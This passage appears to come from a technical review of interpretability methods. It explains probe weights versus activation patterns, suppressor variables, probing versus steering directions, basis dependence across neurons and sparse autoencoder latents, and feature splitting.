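With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio of x₂'s weight to x₁'s is −1.01, so x₂'s weight is slightly larger in magnitude. Subtracting 1.01x₂ from x₁ reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 0.89 to 0.54 and raises accuracy from about 87 to 97 per cent. A classifier that used only x₂ would be right half the time.

The signal always moves x along (1,0), but the filter depends on the noise. If the noise in x₁ and the noise in x₂ are uncorrelated, the filter is also (1,0). If they are negatively correlated, x₂ has a positive weight. If the noise in x₂ is much smaller than the noise in x₁ but strongly correlated with it, x₂ can have more than twice the weight of x₁. The size and sign of a variable's weight therefore don't show how that variable is related to the concept.

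### From filter to pattern

To recover the pattern, Haufe and colleagues reversed the regression. A probe predicts the concept from the measurements, whereas the reversed regression predicts each measurement from the probe's output, y = w · x. The slope for the measurement xⱼ is its covariance with y divided by the variance of y. Since y is a weighted sum of the measurements, its covariance with xⱼ is the same weighted sum of their covariances with xⱼ. Doing this for every measurement gives

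pattern = Cov(x) w / Var(y)

where Cov(x) is the matrix of covariances between the measurements. The variance in the denominator affects only the pattern's length, so many papers leave it out and define the pattern as the covariance matrix times the weights.

In the Gaussian example, x₁ has a variance of 1.8, made up of 1 from the signal and 0.8 from the noise. The variance of x₂ is 0.5 and the covariance is 0.506. With w = (1,−1.012), the product Cov(x)w has the entries

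1.8 − 0.506 × 1.012 = 1.288

0.506 − 0.5 × 1.012 = 0

The variance of the output is also 1.288, so the pattern is exactly (1,0). The second entry is zero for any values of s₁, s₂ and c, because the classifier subtracts all the noise in x₁ that x₂ can predict, which leaves an output uncorrelated with x₂.

For one important type of probe, the pattern is available without any training. The Fisher discriminant is the weight vector that best separates the averages of two classes relative to the spread within each class. Its formula is w = Σ⁻¹Δ, where Σ is the covariance matrix within the classes and Δ is the difference between the class means. If a share p of the examples contains the concept, the total covariance is

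Cov(x) = Σ + p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ

Multiplying this by w gives

Cov(x)w = Δ + p(1 − p)Δ(ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ) = (1 + p(1 − p)ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ)Δ

The expression in front of the final Δ is a single number, so the pattern is proportional to the difference of means, which is the average activation vector with the concept minus the average without it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) uses this result to explain why detecting a concept and changing it may require different directions. Many steering methods already use the difference of means.

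The pattern also depends on other units. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives the general formula for several outputs, which multiplies Cov(x)W by the inverse of the outputs' covariance matrix. W contains one filter per output. When the outputs are uncorrelated, each pattern is the same as it would be alone, but otherwise it depends on which other outputs the analysis includes.

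Suppose that two concepts have the directions (1,0) and (1,1) and that their values have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The filter for the first concept is (1,−1) whatever the correlation. But a regression of the measurements on the first concept alone gives the pattern

(1,0) + 0.5 · (1,1) = (1.5,0.5)

Including the second concept restores (1,0). This is the omitted-variable formula again, which also applies to a difference of means. If the French texts in a dataset are longer than the others, the difference of means for French will include part of the direction for length. So a filter depends on the other units' directions, while a pattern calculated for one concept at a time depends on how that concept correlates with others in the data.

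### Which explanation methods give weight to suppressors

Many methods for explaining a model's predictions score the importance of each input variable. Wilming and colleagues calculated these scores for the optimal classifier in the Gaussian example. When the two noises are correlated, most of the methods give x₂ a nonzero score.

| Method | What it calculates | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in the output per unit change in one input, with the others fixed | Not zero |
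| Integrated gradients | Gradients added up along a path from a reference input | Not zero |
| LIME | Weights of a simple model fitted around one input | Not zero |
| SHAP | Average change in the output when a variable's value becomes known | Not zero |
| Permutation importance | Loss of performance after shuffling one variable | Not zero |
| Partial dependence plot | Average output at each value of a variable, ignoring its correlations | Not zero |
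| Counterfactual explanation | Smallest change to the input that reverses the decision | Not zero |
| M-plot | Average output among examples with a given value of a variable | Zero |
| FIRM | How much the averages in the M-plot vary | Zero |
| Pattern | Covariance of each variable with the output | Zero |

The partial dependence plot and the M-plot, which both show the classifier's average output against x₂, reveal where the difference comes from. The partial dependence plot combines each value of x₂ with every value of x₁ in the data, as if the two were unrelated, so the output falls steadily as x₂ rises. The M-plot uses only the x₁ values that actually occur with each x₂. A high x₂ tends to come with a high x₁, so their contributions cancel on average and the line is flat.

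Shuffling also separates x₂ from the noise it normally cancels. The classifier then subtracts unrelated noise from x₁, and its accuracy falls from 97 to about 81 per cent, which is lower than with x₁ alone. Many researchers test an explanation by removing or altering the variables it ranks highly and checking whether performance drops. As *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out, an explanation that gives x₂ a high score would pass this test.

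Wilming and colleagues attribute the zero scores to the use of correlations in the training data. However, using these correlations does not guarantee a zero score, because one version of SHAP uses them and still gives x₂ a nonzero score. Another method divides R², the share of variance explained, among the variables. It gives x₂ a score of zero if it uses only the classifier with both variables, but a nonzero score if researchers train a separate classifier for each subset of variables.

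### Whether a suppressor is important

Researchers disagree about whether a nonzero score for x₂ is an error. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes two definitions of importance. Under the first, a variable is important if it influences the model's decision, which in a linear model means it has a nonzero weight. Under the second, it must also have a statistical relationship with the target. The suppressor x₂ is important only under the first definition.

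They argue for the second because people tend to assume such a relationship when an explanation highlights a variable. In their example, sex, like age in the earlier blood pressure case, is unrelated to the disease, but a model needs it to correct a physiological marker. A clinician who sees that sex influences the diagnosis may wrongly conclude that it is associated with the disease. Similarly, *Explainable AI needs formalization* argues that a hiring model with a nonzero weight on a protected attribute may be using the attribute to predict performance or removing the attribute's effect from another variable.

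However, deleting x₂ as unimportant would lower the classifier's accuracy by about 10 percentage points. *Explainable AI needs formalization* acknowledges that a developer looking for unused variables, a physician checking for biologically irrelevant ones and a regulator investigating discrimination need different information, and that no current method provides all of it.

The same paper uses a second example to question what it means for a model to "use" a variable. Let x₁ = y − x₂, where y is the target and x₂ is independent of it. The best weights are (1,1), since x₁ + x₂ = y. If someone edits the recorded value of x₂ and leaves x₁ alone, the output changes by the same amount. But if x₂ changes in the world, x₁ changes by the opposite amount, and the output stays the same. As with the rectangle's width, the effect of x₂ depends on what else stays fixed.

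A weight describes how the output changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed. The pattern describes which inputs vary with the output in the data, and its entry for x₂ is zero. The two definitions of importance are therefore compatible. The filter shows which entries of an activation vector a probe needs, while the pattern shows how the activations differ when the concept is present.

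The statistical definition also has a difficulty, because some variables are informative only in combination. Gjølbye and colleagues construct a case in which the label is the sign of s₁s₂, and the model receives x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where s₁, s₂ and d are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. The variables x₁ and x₂ contain the values that determine the label, but neither is related to it individually. A rule that requires each variable to be related to the label on its own would reject both, along with the suppressor x₃.

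Gjølbye and colleagues propose PatternLocal for such non-linear models. It fits a linear model around one input, then calculates that model's pattern from the training examples nearby. In their example, it gives x₃ a score close to zero while keeping x₁ and x₂. But the neighbourhood has to be large enough to preserve the correlations in the data. In a very small round neighbourhood, the examples vary about equally in every direction, so the covariance matrix is nearly a multiple of the identity and the pattern is almost parallel to the weights again.

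### Weights and patterns in language models

In two dimensions the filter and the pattern were 45 degrees apart, but they can be much further apart in a language model, whose activation vectors have thousands of entries with correlated noise. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, measured this angle for 150 probes, covering 25 tasks and three layers in each of two models. They copied individual activation vectors from a model's step-by-step reasoning into runs where the model had to answer immediately. The probes predicted whether the copied vector would lead to the right answer.

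The median cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern was 0.30 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B (angles of about 73 and 77 degrees). The median cosine between the pattern and the difference of means was 0.99. The proof above covers only the Fisher discriminant, but these were logistic-regression probes, so the pattern and the difference of means also have nearly the same direction for a common type of trained probe.

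They also trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine between them was 0.82 and 0.84 for the weights in the two models, but 0.99 for the patterns and the differences of means. One likely reason is that the weights depend on the inverse of the covariance matrix, which magnifies errors in directions where the data vary little. A difference of means requires only two averages.

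These cosines depend on how the axes are scaled. If we double every value of x₁ in the first two-variable example, the pattern becomes (2,0) and the filter becomes (0.5,−1). The angle between them increases from 45 to 63 degrees, although the probe gives the same answers. The angle of 73 degrees is therefore specific to the model's usual coordinates and could be different in others.

Even probes for the same concept can have nearly unrelated weights. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied conflicts between a developer's instructions and a user's, such as when one asks for JSON and the other for plain text. They used three methods to look for a direction in Llama-3.1-8B that predicts which instruction the model will follow. The best accuracy was 0.81 for the difference of means, 0.92 for logistic regression, and 0.97 for a covariance-adjusted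 direction, which is essentially a Fisher discriminant. The average absolute cosine between the last two directions was 0.30, while the difference of means averaged 0.07 with logistic regression and 0.02 with the covariance-adjusted direction. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would average about 0.01.

A difference of means can also be unstable. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, compared sentiment directions in English, Hausa and Yoruba across four models. For each language they used pairs of pleased and annoyed messages on 25 topics. They repeatedly divided 15 of the topics into two groups, calculated a difference of means for each group and measured the cosine between the two differences. When they read the activations at the last position of the text, the average cosine ranged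 from 0.74 to 0.87 for English, 0.59 to 0.76 for Hausa, and 0.10 to 0.40 for Yoruba.

Probes still predicted sentiment better than chance in every case that could be evaluated. In one model, the Yoruba directions had an average cosine of only 0.10, but a probe at the same layer was right 62.5 per cent of the time. An accurate probe therefore doesn't guarantee that another sample of texts would produce a similar direction. Probe weights agreed with each other even less than differences of means did in all 23 combinations of model, language and way of reading the activations, and the difference was statistically clear in 17. The exact cosines are uncertain because each group had only seven or eight topics.

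A stable direction can also represent the wrong property. Said and colleagues calculated a sentiment direction for Yoruba in the model AfroLlama by averaging activations over the whole text. At the layer where this direction was most consistent, it had a cosine of 0.94 between groups, but it also had a cosine of 0.997 with a direction separating long texts from short ones. A pattern calculated for a single concept can pick up a correlated property such as length, and collecting more texts with the same imbalance in length would not correct this.

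### Detecting a concept and steering towards it

If the filter and the pattern differ, a researcher has to choose which one to add when steering a model. In the first two-variable example, adding the pattern (1,0) raises the signal by 1 and leaves the noise unchanged. The filter can be written as

(1,−1) = 2 · (1,0) − 1 · (1,1)

so adding it raises the signal by 2 and lowers the noise by 1. The filter is longer, but even at equal length it changes the signal 1.4 times as much as the pattern does. If a model's later layers read the concept with the same weights as the probe, the probe's weights would be the most efficient direction for changing that reading, at the cost of changing other things too.

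Sadeghi and Becker tested a series of directions between the two,

w(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ

rescaled to length one, where I is the identity matrix. At λ = 0, this is the Fisher discriminant, provided that Σ has an inverse. As λ grows, the correction for noise weakens and the direction approaches the difference of means. They used true and false answers to questions for truthfulness, and positive and negative reviews for sentiment, in versions of LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma with 8 to 12 billion parameters. To make the steering comparison fair, they chose the strength of each direction so that all of them changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

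The best direction for probing differed from the best direction for steering in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Steering worked best along directions closer to the difference of means. At the main layer, the best probes ranked a random example with the concept above one without it 96 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 60 to 89 per cent for the difference of means. But for truthfulness, steering along a direction near the best probe had only 21 to 64 per cent of the effect of steering along the difference of means.

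The limit on side effects allowed the probe-like directions to be 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as the difference of means, so it does not explain their weak steering. These directions had a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker could predict the shape of the steering results fairly well by assuming that only the part of each direction along the difference of means has an effect. This suggests that the later layers do not use the probe's weights to read truthfulness, even though those weights detect it very accurately.

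The results for sentiment were less clear. The best probes steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between the probe and the difference of means was 27 to 56 per cent more effective. But the probes used up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and the start of a concluding sentence. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same text for probing and steering, the advantage of the intermediate direction disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The best probing and steering directions still differed in all three models.

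The directions come from a formula, so the results may not apply to every trained probe. There were also fewer examples than dimensions, so the estimated Σ has no inverse and the series does not reach the Fisher discriminant.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues also found that their most accurate direction, the covariance-adjusted one, steered poorly. Llama-3.1-8B followed the developer in 13 per cent of coherent responses to a set of four conflicts without steering, and in only 16 per cent when this direction was added. Some directions built from probe weights do steer well, however, since adding the average of four logistic-regression probes, one for each conflict, raised the rate to 53 per cent. At a lower strength, the average gave 40 per cent, while the individual probes gave between 11 and 26 per cent. Averaging may have cancelled weights that only removed noise specific to one conflict.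 Balp-Straffon and colleagues did not steer with the difference of means, so the experiment does not show whether it would have worked better.

Filters (such as a probe's weights) and patterns (such as a steering direction) also transfer between models by different rules. Suppose a matrix M approximately converts model A's activation vectors into model B's. A steering direction is a change in the activations, so M converts it too. A probe's weights have to give the converted activations the same score they gave the originals, so the researcher multiplies the weights by the transpose of a matrix that converts B's activations into A's. The two rules give the same result only in special cases, such as when M is a rotation.

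Sadeghi and Becker fitted these matrices on neutral text and applied each rule to the matching kind of vector. Transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probes. Transferred differences of means kept 44 to 93 per cent of the steering effect of the receiving model's own differences of means. This was a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of 12 comparisons. Some of that loss may come from the matrices, which were less accurate on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment than on neutral text.

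## How probe results change between neurons, rotated axes and sparse features

A researcher can train a probe for a concept on a network's neurons, on rotated axes or on the latents of a sparse autoencoder. If the results differ, the difference may come from how the network represents the concept, or only from the coordinates used to describe the activations. How much the coordinates can matter depends on the type of probe.

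### Probes that use every coordinate

Suppose that an invertible matrix A converts each activation vector x into new coordinates, x′ = Ax. A probe with weights w computes w · x. In the new coordinates the weights

w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw

give

w′ · x′ = wᵀA⁻¹Ax = w · x

so the score is the same on every input. This is the rule for transferring a probe between models, applied here to two descriptions of one model. Any predictions that a linear probe can make in one basis it can also make in the other, and the best possible fit to the training data is the same in both. A linear probe with no penalty on its weights therefore has the same accuracy on neurons as on any invertible recombination of them. Only the individual weights change, since each new coordinate measures something different.

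This argument assumes that one set of predictions fits the training data best. If some probe separates the two classes perfectly, as often happens when there are more dimensions than examples, logistic regression without a penalty has no finite solution. The result then depends on the training procedure, which may depend on the coordinates.

In practice, most researchers add a penalty. Ridge regression penalises the squared length of the weight vector, which in the new coordinates is

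‖w′‖² = wᵀ(AᵀA)⁻¹w

This equals ‖w‖² for every w only if AᵀA is the identity matrix, that is, if A is a rotation or a reflection. Stretching an axis changes the penalty. If we multiply one coordinate by 10, the probe needs only a tenth of the weight on it, which reduces that weight's penalty to a hundredth, so ridge regression relies on that coordinate more. A probe that uses the difference of means as its weights also makes the same predictions after a rotation, but not after stretching. Rescaling every coordinate to the same standard deviation, a common step before training, makes even a ridge probe's predictions depend on the choice of axes, because rescaling after a rotation stretches the space in different directions than rescaling without one.

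### A concept on one axis

An L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights, and its value survives only reordering the axes and flipping their signs. A 45-degree rotation is enough to change it. Let an activation vector have two entries, c and d, each equal to 1 or −1 with no relation between them, and let c be the concept. The rotated coordinates are

u = (c + d)/√2 and v = (c − d)/√2

and the concept is now c = (u + v)/√2. When c and d differ, u is zero and gives no information about c, which happens half the time. A probe that uses only u is therefore right in 75 per cent of cases, and the same is true of v.

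| | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with both coordinates | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy with the best single coordinate | 100% | 75% |
| Length of the weight vector | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 1 | 1.41 |

If the researcher had wanted to know c + d instead, they would have needed one coordinate on the rotated axes but two on the original axes. Whether a single unit represents a concept therefore depends on both the concept and the basis.

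When a concept lies on an axis, a method that favours few coordinates can learn it from less data. Ng proved in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* that the number of examples needed for logistic regression with an L1 penalty grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant inputs. For any method whose predictions stay the same when all the inputs are rotated together, the number grows at least linearly in the worst case, because the method treats an axis like any other direction.

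Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, used this dependence on the basis as a research tool. They trained k-sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that use at most k neurons, to detect more than 100 features in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They varied k from 256 down to 1. A single neuron could detect some features well, such as whether a text is in French. Probes that distinguished true from false statements, however, kept improving until k was about 1,024, where they reached 90 per cent accuracy.

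The smallest sufficient k is not the number of neurons that represent a concept. Three neurons that each respond to many unrelated phrases can, when added together, identify "social security" almost perfectly. A probe for athletes might also need several neurons, but because each one responds to a different sport. Gurnee and colleagues point out that accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish these cases.

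Probe results also depend on how the neurons are chosen. Testing every possible set of k neurons is usually infeasible, so researchers first rank them individually, often by the difference between their average activations with and without the concept. In the earlier Gaussian example, this ranking would discard the suppressor x₂ because its average is the same in both classes, even though the best classifier depends on it.

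### Neurons and random directions

One sparse probe provides little evidence about whether a network favours its own axes. Comparing those axes with random ones over many concepts can provide more, because nobody has chosen the random axes to suit the concepts. Early studies of this kind reached conflicting results.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, collected the images that most strongly activated single units in a digit classifier and in AlexNet, a network that classifies photographs. They then did the same for random directions in activation space. The images for a random direction had as much in common as those for a unit. For example, one direction picked out digits with a loop at the lower left. They concluded that the space as a whole, rather than the individual units, contains the meaningful information.

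In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used a stricter test on 256 units of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in the top 0.5 per cent and compared them with regions that people had labelled with concepts such as "lamp". A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap was more than 4 per cent of the combined area. After a random rotation of the 256 axes, the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent, and it fell less after smaller rotations.

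The rotation did not affect what the network could do, because the next layer could reverse it and produce the same outputs. The number of detectors fell because the coordinates changed, which shows that training had placed many concepts near the network's own axes. A later paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), compared the best detector of each concept before and after rotation. For most concepts, the best original unit was better than the best rotated one.

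The different tests probably explain much of the disagreement. If a network places similar images close together, the most extreme images in almost any direction will resemble each other. The overlap test requires a match with one particular concept.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that the examples a neuron responds to most strongly can be misleading. Among questions from Quora, one neuron in the final layer of BERT, a language model, responded most strongly to those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, it responded most strongly to sentences that began with a date, and in novels, to descriptions of people taking objects out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

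Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set came from a neuron, a random direction or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons and 82 per cent of those for random directions, but in only 14 per cent of the random draws. Across four datasets, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. The neuron's direction and the rest of the basis were the same for every dataset, so the apparent meaning depended on the texts. Bolukbasi and colleagues say this is partly because the datasets occupy separate regions of the activation space, each with its own clusters of similar sentences.

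### Why some axes are special

Neurons did no better than random directions in BERT's final layer, but they did much better in AlexNet. One reason is that AlexNet applies a ReLU to each unit separately, an operation that depends on the axes. A ReLU turns (1,−1) into (1,0). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees as before, (1,−1) has the coordinates u = 0 and v = √2. A ReLU leaves both unchanged, so rotating back gives (1,−1) again. A network whose ReLUs acted on the rotated axes would therefore compute a different function.

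Researchers call a basis privileged if something in the architecture or training treats its axes differently from other directions. Each layer of a language model contains an MLP, a block that multiplies the activation vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each entry and multiplies by a second matrix. The outputs of the non-linear function are the MLP neurons. The MLP adds its output to the residual stream, a running total to which every layer contributes. Layers read from and write to this total through matrices, which could be adjusted to compensate if the residual stream were rotated. Gurnee and colleagues therefore expect features to line up with MLP neurons but not with the axes of the residual stream.

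They tested the first expectation with probes for two-word phrases such as "prime factors". They compared the best 50 single neurons in a layer with the best 50 coordinates after multiplying the activations by a random matrix, and repeated this with five matrices. Probes on single neurons were more accurate. Such a matrix would not have affected a probe that used all the coordinates, so the difference comes from how the features line up with the neurons.

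In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) report that, in practice, some axes of the residual stream behave unlike random directions. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, a standard method for adjusting a network's weights during training. Unlike ordinary gradient descent, Adam scales the step for each weight by the size of that weight's recent gradients, which makes the result depend on the axes. In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a language model with 12 million parameters had no privileged residual basis when trained with stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduces a version of Adam that calculates its scaling in a rotated basis, which almost eliminates the unusually large activations on particular axes.

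An axis can be privileged without being meaningful. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) reports experiments that fitted a matrix with Adam before and after changing the basis. Reordering axes and flipping signs made no difference, while a general rotation changed the fitted matrix by about a third of its size. But over twelve problems, the rotation did not make recovery systematically better or worse. The starting weights had no preferred direction, so no basis could be best for Adam on average.

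### Probes on the latents of a sparse autoencoder

Replacing neurons with SAE latents is not an invertible change of basis. The encoder's ReLU discards information, and there are usually more latents than dimensions. But the decoder is linear, so a probe on the reconstruction x̂ can be written as a probe on the latents:

w · x̂ = w · b + (w · d₁)z₁ + … + (w · dₘ)zₘ

A linear probe on all the latents can match any linear probe on the reconstruction. It may do worse than a probe on the original activations if the reconstruction loses information, or better if the encoder's non-linearity helps.

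In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) describe their network, which summarises each event in the IceCube neutrino detector as a vector with 256 entries. They trained an SAE with 1,024 latents, of which 16 are active on average, and its reconstructions accounted for 99.4 per cent of the variance. They then used linear probes to predict properties of the light pattern. The table gives R² for four of these properties, and the number of latents needed to reach 90 per cent of the score obtained with all latents.

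| Property | All 256 entries | All latents | Best single latent | Latents for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | .78 | .78 | .36 | 32 |
| Linearity | .52 | .53 | .12 | 128 |
| Vertical extent | .67 | .67 | .10 | 256 |
| Concentration of charge | .60 | .51 | .05 | 256 |

The two full probes have nearly equal scores on every property except the concentration of charge, so the SAE kept the information about the others, but it did not collect it in a few latents. For two of the properties, the sparse probe needed as many latents as the original vector has entries. These counts are upper limits, because the procedure adds latents one at a time and may miss a smaller set. They also depend on the layer. Five layers earlier, 16 latents were enough for duration and 64 for the concentration of charge.

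The same study compares single SAE latents with a rotated basis from principal component analysis, in which each successive axis captures as much of the remaining variance as possible. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues measured each unit's AUC, which is how often it ranks a random event of one type above a random event of another. The tenth principal component scored 0.85 each for cleanly recorded events, events dominated by poorly recorded pulses, and bright events. One latent reached 0.91 for the clean events and another 0.84 for the poorly recorded ones, but a latent whose average activation rises with brightness scored only 0.53 for bright events. In this detector, clean events also tend to be bright. The rotated basis therefore has one axis for several related properties, while the SAE has separate latents for some of them, and neither is better for every concept.

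Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made a much broader comparison, using activations from the language model Gemma-2-9B on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. For the SAE probes, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them with an L1 penalty. They also trained probes on the original activations, using methods including logistic regression with a ridge penalty, nearest neighbours and small neural networks. For each task, they chose the best method on validation data and measured its AUC on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without.

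With plentiful, balanced data, an SAE probe was the chosen method in 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also did not help when one class was rare or when there were few examples. Ng's result suggests that sparse probes should have their greatest advantage with few examples, if each concept depends on a handful of latents. The experiment found no average gain with training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples, so the latents probably did not match these concepts closely enough. Because the concepts were readable from the original activations, the result is evidence about the SAE's units rather than about what the model represents.

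A latent labelled as detecting mentions of living rooms responded to something narrower than its label. It had an AUC of 0.99 for English sentences containing "living room". When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent did not fire on the French phrase at all.

The result also depends on which probes the SAE probes are compared with. An earlier study had found a small advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this approach on 60 datasets, and SAE probes outperformed ordinary probes that used only the last position 19.6 per cent of the time. When the ordinary probes could also combine information from the whole text, the share fell to 8.7 per cent.

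Using a single latent did help with a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, and the vote differed from the label for 25 per cent of them. On those sentences, a probe on one latent matched the vote more often than a probe on 128 latents, which matched it more often than a probe on the original activations. A probe with fewer weights is probably less able to learn the labelling errors. Over all the sentences, however, the three probes were about equally accurate.

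### Circuits in the neuron basis

A circuit is a set of units that can produce a particular behaviour when all other units are held at their average values. Researchers had often built circuits from SAE latents because circuits built from neurons seemed to need far too many units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that this conclusion depended on which of the model's internal values were counted as neurons.

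Earlier comparisons used the entries of the MLP's output, after the second matrix, but Arora and colleagues used the entries that the non-linear function acts on directly, before that matrix. They studied subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, such as choosing "are" after "The parents". They scored each unit's influence on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the most influential units and tested the resulting circuit on 40 other pairs. A good circuit had to preserve the model's preference for the correct verb, and removing the circuit had to destroy that preference.

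Circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs that performed similarly. The MLP's second weight matrix mixes the neurons' contributions, so a few active neurons can change nearly every entry of the output. The model was the same in both cases, so the difference in size comes entirely from where the researchers described it and which coordinates they used. An MLP has more neurons than outputs, so going from one to the other is not a pure rotation.

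SAE latents still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons until Arora and colleagues changed how they scored each unit's influence. Their first method averaged gradients along a path between two inputs. The second calculated a single gradient in a copy of the model that replaced non-linear operations with linear approximations around the input. With the second method, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, and the gap between neurons and SAE latents closed. The apparent sparsity of a basis therefore depends partly on how well researchers can find its important units.

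The neuron basis, unlike an arbitrary rotation, is part of the model's own computation, so a small circuit in it is evidence about the model. Individual neurons may still be hard to interpret. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method found 257 influential neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. They acknowledge that a fairly complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

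### Changing the labels of an Othello probe

A researcher can also keep the activations the same and redefine the concept being probed. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers trained a language model on sequences of moves in Othello, a board game in which black and white take turns placing discs. The model learned to predict legal moves without seeing a board. Linear probes could not reliably tell whether a square was black, white or empty, but non-linear probes could, so the model seemed to represent the board non-linearly.

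Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player about to move. Linear probes then reached 99.6 per cent accuracy. With the old labels, the best linear probe reached 75.0 per cent and the best non-linear probe 98.7 per cent. Always guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game gave 61.8 per cent.

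The two sets of labels differ by a factor that depends on whose turn it is. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let p be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc's colour is then mp, with 1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can read m or p if each has its own direction, but no threshold on a weighted sum of the two gives the right colour in more than three of the four combinations. A non-linear probe can compute the product.

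A linear probe on all 512 coordinates performs the same in every basis, so no invertible change of basis could have closed this gap. The apparent non-linearity came from using one set of colour labels for both players' turns. Restricting the data to black's turns could have closed the gap, because "black" and "mine" mean the same thing on those turns.

The new labels also suit the task because the rules for a legal move depend on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent, not on their colours (*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, 2023). Nanda and colleagues tested whether the model uses these directions by adding them to the activations to change a disc's owner, then comparing the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Adding the directions reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

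A linear probe can succeed on labels that don't match the model's own units. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a model with one direction for "red" and another for "triangle". A probe that adds the two and sets a high threshold will detect red triangles, even if the model has no separate representation of them.

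## How features split and combine as the dictionary grows

An SAE with enough latents can give red triangles their own latent, even if the model represents "red" and "triangle" only as separate features. This depends largely on the size of the SAE's dictionary, which the researcher chooses before training. When researchers train larger SAEs on the same activation vectors, several narrower latents often replace one broad latent, which is called feature splitting. Some of the new latents also combine properties that a smaller dictionary represented separately, which is called composition.

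### One latent becomes several

Bricken and colleagues described splitting in SAEs of different sizes trained on one small language model. Their main example was base64, a format for encoding arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The SAE with 512 latents had one base64 latent, which seemed to fire on every part of a base64 string. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

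One of the three latents fired mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded the strings that activated it most strongly and found ordinary ASCII text. Together, the three seemed to cover the inputs that activated the original latent.

The new latents also differed slightly in their effects. The digit latent promoted almost the same continuations as the letter latent, but gave much less weight to another digit. Bricken and colleagues think this is because the model receives text in chunks, and two neighbouring digits would usually be in the same chunk. Splitting here revealed a distinction that matters for the model's predictions. Similarly, a latent for "the" in mathematical prose promoted general words such as "denominator" and "theorem". In a larger SAE, a version for machine learning promoted "dataset" and "classifier",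 and one for abstract algebra promoted "quotient" and "subgroup".

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an SAE with unlimited latents would return an idealised set of "true features". Many of these would lie in tight clusters, and a small dictionary would cover each cluster with a single, more general latent. A small dictionary would then summarise the true features, and its exact size would matter little. However, they also found that latents could merge as well as split from one dictionary size to the next, so the refinement was more complex than a tree.

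In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found splitting in a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. One San Francisco latent in the smallest SAE became two in the next and eleven in the largest. The larger SAEs also had a group of earthquake latents with no apparent counterpart in the smallest one, so not every new latent came from splitting an old one.

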